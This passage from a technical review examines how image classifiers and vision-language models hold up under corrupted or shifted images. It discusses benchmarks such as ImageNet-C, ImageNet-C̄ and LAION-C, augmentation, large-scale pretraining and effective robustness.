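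Whether adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues tested it on a slightly different set of 15 corruptions and found that it raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%. They also computed mCE with the ordinary model instead of AlexNet as the baseline, and the adversarially trained model scored 108, worse than the ordinary model's 100. The score is high partly because mCE averages error ratios, and the adversarially trained model makes nearly three times as many errors as the ordinary model on fog.

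### Resemblance between training and test images

The main objection to the augmentation results is that the training images may resemble the test corruptions, which the rules allow. AugMix, for example, averages several copies of a picture shifted sideways, and the result looks much like motion blur. Mintun and colleagues found that geometric operations such as shifting improved accuracy on motion blur, while colour operations did not.

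To measure resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that this layer computes for image x. The effect of an alteration t is its average effect on those numbers:

f(t) = average over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

minimum over a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

where a runs over 100,000 random samples of the augmentation and c over 100 samples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample because a few similar training images are enough. In a preliminary test, a network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur handled impulse noise well until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

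Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance between the augmentations and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

They then built new test sets, CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They selected ten corruptions, such as checkerboard patterns and sparkles, from 30 new candidates, choosing those least similar to the original corruptions. They set the severities so that an ordinary model made about as many errors as on the original test sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation method. The last two columns show gains over an ordinarily trained model evaluated on the same test set.

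| Training | Error, old set (%) | Error, new set (%) | Gain, old set (points) | Gain, new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, ResNet-50** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| **CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2** | | | | |
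| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | | |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 11.1 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of each image, loses almost all its advantage on the new ImageNet set. AugMix and DeepAugment keep between 55% and 70% of theirs. Five ImageNet models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, and three of them did better on the new set, so the new sets are not simply harder.

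These percentages also depend on the choice of corruptions. Removing two of the ten new ones shrinks AugMix's gain on ImageNet from 5.3 points to 3.1. However, Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose dissimilar corruptions, and a real camera may produce more familiar ones.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues also fits the idea that resemblance matters. They trained networks on all corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 91.9% over the 13 corruptions they tried, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary model. Accuracy on shot noise, for instance, rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but the training images still included other kinds of noise.

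Some leaderboard entries train on actual test corruptions, rather than similar ones. For example, RobustBench lists a model at 85.04% that Kireev and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, on half of the images. They present that result only as an illustration.

Evidence from real photographs is more favourable to augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. But ImageNet-C already contains four types of blur, so this result does not show that the gains extend to unfamiliar corruptions.

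In May 2022, RobustBench added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that use the geometry of the scene, so that fog, for example, can thicken with distance. Croce and colleagues adopted it partly because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. It differs less from ImageNet-C than ImageNet-C̄ does, since it also includes fog, motion blur and noise. The leaderboard still ranks models by ImageNet-C alone, so a method that improves only on the older corruptions can take first place.

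## Large pretraining and tests on unfamiliar corruptions

DeiT-B's 67.55%, the ImageNet-C record on RobustBench, appeared in 2022. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) had already reported 76.5% on images of the same size, using a model that learned from a huge collection of pictures outside ImageNet. Researchers usually use such collections for pretraining, which means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task tested.

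### Scores beyond the leaderboard

In Noisy Student, a teacher network trained on ImageNet labels pictures from a pool of 300 million. A student network at least as large as the teacher then trains on these pictures and on ImageNet. The student's task is harder than the teacher's because its pictures are distorted and parts of its network are switched off at random during training. The student then becomes the next teacher. After three rounds, the mCE was 28.3, compared with 42.5 for the same network without the extra pictures and self-training.

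Later models learned from unlabeled pictures before the final step. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) gives networks a quarter of a picture's patches and trains them to reconstruct the rest. *DINOv2* (2023) and *DINOv3* (2025) train networks to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Pictures used before the final step | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
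|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Noisy Student, EfficientNet-L2 | 480 million | 300 million, plus ImageNet | 88.4 | 28.3 |
| 2021 | Masked autoencoder, ViT-H | about 630 million | 1.28 million (ImageNet only) | 86.9 | 33.8 |
| 2023 | DINOv2, ViT-g | about 1.1 billion | 142 million | 86.5 | 28.2 |
| 2025 | DINOv3, ViT-7B | 7 billion | about 1.7 billion | 88.4 | 19.6 |

Converting DeiT-B's corruption accuracy to mCE gives about 41, more than twice DINOv3's. Converting DINOv3's mCE to corruption accuracy gives about 84.5%, only four points below its clean accuracy. For Noisy Student, the same conversion gives 77.7%, compared with a measured 77.8%.

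The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two models were fine-tuned in full on ImageNet, while the DINO scores come from a linear probe, which freezes the network and trains a single final layer. The masked autoencoder's mCE is 33.8 with full fine-tuning but 61.4 with a linear probe. Image size also affects the scores. *DINOv3* tested the older DINOv2 network on larger inputs and reported an mCE of 24.1, so nearly half of the apparent gain between the two generations comes from how the score was measured.

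### Data, size and training method

The data, the network and the training method also all change from one row of the table to the next. A few studies vary one of these at a time.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) trained a large ResNet on every combination of several dataset sizes and training lengths. At any fixed training length, more data lowered the error on out-of-distribution test sets (images unlike those in the training data). Increasing the dataset from 1 million to 13 million images and training for ten times as many steps cut these errors by 20 to 30%.

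Transformers depend even more on pretraining data. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), vision transformers pretrained on a small dataset did worse on corrupted images than ResNets of similar size, and making them larger did not help. When pretrained on 300 million images, they beat the ResNets on most corruptions, and larger transformers did better still.

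However, pretraining on the largest dataset does not always give the best results. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) compared the same transformers after different pretraining. The medium-sized ViT-B did best with the largest collection, over 2 billion pictures, but the larger ViT-L did best with one built around 400 million. In the *DINOv2* results, OpenCLIP, which learned from 2 billion captioned pictures, has almost the same clean accuracy as DINOv2 (86.2% against 86.5%) but a much worse mCE (45.3 against 28.2).

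The training method can greatly affect robustness to corruptions. *MultiMAE* (2022) compared methods using the same network and ImageNet pictures. The original DINO method had an mCE of 45.5 and a masked autoencoder 51.6, although their clean accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. Ordinary supervised training scored 49.7, so masked training made this network slightly worse on corruptions. Masked training helped the larger ViT-H considerably, with an mCE of 33.8 against 41.3 for supervised training on the same pictures.

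Within the DINOv2 family, mCE falls from 54.4 for the smallest network to 42.7, 31.5 and 28.2 for successively larger ones. The last step lowers mCE by 3.3 but raises clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, a larger model does not always have a lower mCE. *DINOv3* reports an mCE of 33.0 for EVA-CLIP, which has 18 billion parameters, worse than that of the much smaller DINOv2.

A network can also become robust by imitating a pretrained model, without training on the large dataset itself. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained a ViT-L to imitate DINOv2's largest network, using only 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Its mCE was 29.9, slightly better than the 31.4 of DINOv2's own ViT-L. Its accuracy was lower on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, at 68.7% against 71.4%.

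### The objection that web pictures already contain the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ban on training with the test corruptions is hard to apply when the training data is billions of pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that such data already contains blur, noise and compression damage. If so, a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. They offer three kinds of evidence, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures.

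They first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar-looking pictures for all four groups. The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or how much they raise a model's score.

Li and colleagues also found that modern models score close together near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on LAION-C, a new test with stranger distortions. They acknowledge that a high score can mean either that the test is familiar or that the model generalises well. LAION-C is also difficult partly because they selected distortions that had proved hard in early trials.

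The third kind of evidence is a distance between collections of pictures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network computes a list of features for each picture, and the FID compares the average μ and the covariance Σ of those features in the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but the FID describes whole collections, and a small share of blurred pictures in LAION might teach a network to handle blur while barely changing the average. Without a figure for unaltered ImageNet photographs, it is also unclear how much of the 40 comes from the corruptions.

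Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of familiar pictures more directly in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed pictures from the LAION training set until it was no more similar to several test sets than ImageNet is, then retrained CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall, so similarity could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

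Their later work, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), was less favourable to CLIP. It filtered the training set by style, for example by training only on natural photographs and testing on drawings and paintings. It found that training images similar in style to the test images explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. Both experiments concern style and content. An equivalent experiment for blur and noise would require removing every blurred or noisy picture from the training set.

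### Results on LAION-C

LAION-C has six artificial distortions at five strengths. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied the distortions to 273 pictures from each category, which gives about 131,000 test images. They tuned the strongest level so that either people or a standard ViT-B would do no better than guessing.

They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. In each of the 11,400 human trials, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to choose a class. The next table shows one model, a ViT-H pretrained on LAION, before and after fine-tuning on pictures with the same distortions. The last two columns give the best score for each distortion among the main models and among the people.

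| Distortion | Effect on the picture | ViT-H (%) | ViT-H, fine-tuned (%) | Best model (%) | Best person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a picture of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions and colours sideways | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
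| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other pictures | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 |

Two of the scores before fine-tuning are doubtful because a breakdown by corruption strength in the appendix averages about 45% for Stickers and 12% for Geometric Shapes, instead of the reported 24.6% and 64.4%.

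Fine-tuning raised the model's average accuracy from about 57% to 88%, so the distorted images still contain enough information to classify most of them. The gain also shows how much a model can benefit from training on the exact distortions in a test, and the concern is that models benefit this way on ImageNet-C.

However, the best models beat the best person on four distortions, nearly tie on Glitched and lose clearly only on Mosaic. The strongest model overall, EVA-G, averages 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the people tested and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Familiarity cannot easily explain EVA-G's gain of almost 48 points over the ResNet-50, because these distortions hardly ever occur on the web.

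Some of the models' lead over people may have other causes. Each person saw only two distortions, so the best person for each distortion is the best of about six, while the best model comes from a much larger group. When the object is partly covered, models may also use bits of the background. At the highest strength, the Stickers distortion hides about 92% of the object.

Li and colleagues suggest that masked pretraining may help with partly covered images, since it trains a network to cope with missing patches. That would be another case of training that resembles the test. But the explanation is incomplete, because BEiT-v2-L, which was also pretrained by masking, scores 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

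ImageNet-C still ranks models in much the same order. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two tests is 0.66, so both rank the same model higher in about 83% of pairs.

### Effective robustness and natural photographs

Artificial distortions are convenient for testing, but users mostly need models that work on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether robustness to corruption carries over to unaltered pictures from other sources.

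A more accurate model usually does better on any new test set, so they measured effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the typical accuracy on the new set of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy as f. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 ordinary ImageNet models. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the new set, a model with the same standard accuracy that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

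They tested 204 models. One of the new test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by almost the same procedure as the original ImageNet. Effective robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). Several models gained a lot on corruptions but almost nothing on ImageNetV2.

Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, but its effect was small and unreliable. Noisy Student gained 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images lost 0.2. Corruption training did transfer to one unusual test set, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and on which DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

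Newer models show the same uneven progress. Noisy Student loses 7.5 points of accuracy between the original test set and ImageNetV2. DINOv3 has the same clean accuracy and loses 7.0 points. Over the same period, the best mCE in the table above fell by almost a third.

Progress has been greater on ObjectNet, which contains objects in unusual positions and settings. DINOv3 scores 79.0% on it, against 66.4% for DINOv2. But even on ObjectNet, mCE does not reliably predict accuracy. SigLIP 2, a model trained on captioned pictures, has a worse mCE than DINOv2 (30.0 against 24.1), yet scores 12 points higher on ObjectNet, at 78.6%.

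### Unstable embeddings despite high accuracy

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 models on nine kinds of alteration, including JPEG compression, fog and blur. They found the models generally not robust, a more negative conclusion than the ImageNet-C scores suggest.

They made several altered versions of each picture and computed each version's embedding, the list of numbers that a model produces to represent a picture. They then found the smallest ball that contains all of these embeddings. With embeddings scaled to length 1, a radius of 0 means the alteration doesn't change the embedding, and a radius of 1 means the embeddings scatter in all directions. For DINOv2's ViT-L, the average radius was 0.038 under JPEG compression and 0.146 under defocus blur.

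A classifier can stay accurate when altering a picture moves its embedding, because it only has to rank the correct class first. In the same study, DINOv2's largest model classified 86.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and lost between 0.2 and 4.4 points under the nine alterations. CLIP, which had no ImageNet training, started at 68.4% and lost up to 9.4 points. The verdict also lacks a fixed radius that separates robust models from the rest.

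The movement still matters, because accuracy fell roughly in line with the radius. DINOv2's largest model lost 4.8 points on average on Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dishes, compared with 1.9 on ImageNet. ImageNet scores may therefore understate the loss of accuracy on tasks where classes look more alike.

### Vision-language models

Many current systems, called vision-language models, answer questions about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models, all with open weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The tests covered 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings.

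Most mild alterations did little harm. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on seeing the picture, about 65 to 90% of the mildest settings lowered a model's score by no more than one point. But mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, five times as much as severe darkening (1.6 points). The worst setting for each model reduced its score by between 26 and 34 points. The most damaging alterations stretched or resampled the picture.

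Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any picture, to measure how much each model gains from seeing it. They then divided the loss under each alteration by this gain:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

On MMBench, including the image raises scores by 44 to 51 points, and alterations to the image remove only 3.5 to 7.7% of that gain on average. An average like the one RobustBench reports would make all these models look robust and hide the settings in which they lose about 30 points.

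The losses were smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level reasoning, where they never exceeded 14.5 points. Having the picture raises scores on that test by only 7 to 17 points, so the smaller losses do not show that reasoning makes up for a damaged picture. Larger models did not consistently lose less. On MMBench, the worst loss was 26.3 points for the smallest Qwen model and 29.4 for the largest.

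Some of the alterations go beyond common corruptions. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 most severe settings, but it can also change the correct answer to a question about position.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, ran a much smaller test, blurring 100 pictures that two models had both handled correctly. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, stored at reduced numerical precision, and a different model with 500 million each lost three points. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in precision and design. Further comparisons showed that reduced precision made the Qwen model lose three more points, and that larger Qwen models were more robust to blur. With so few pictures, differences of a few points are uncertain.
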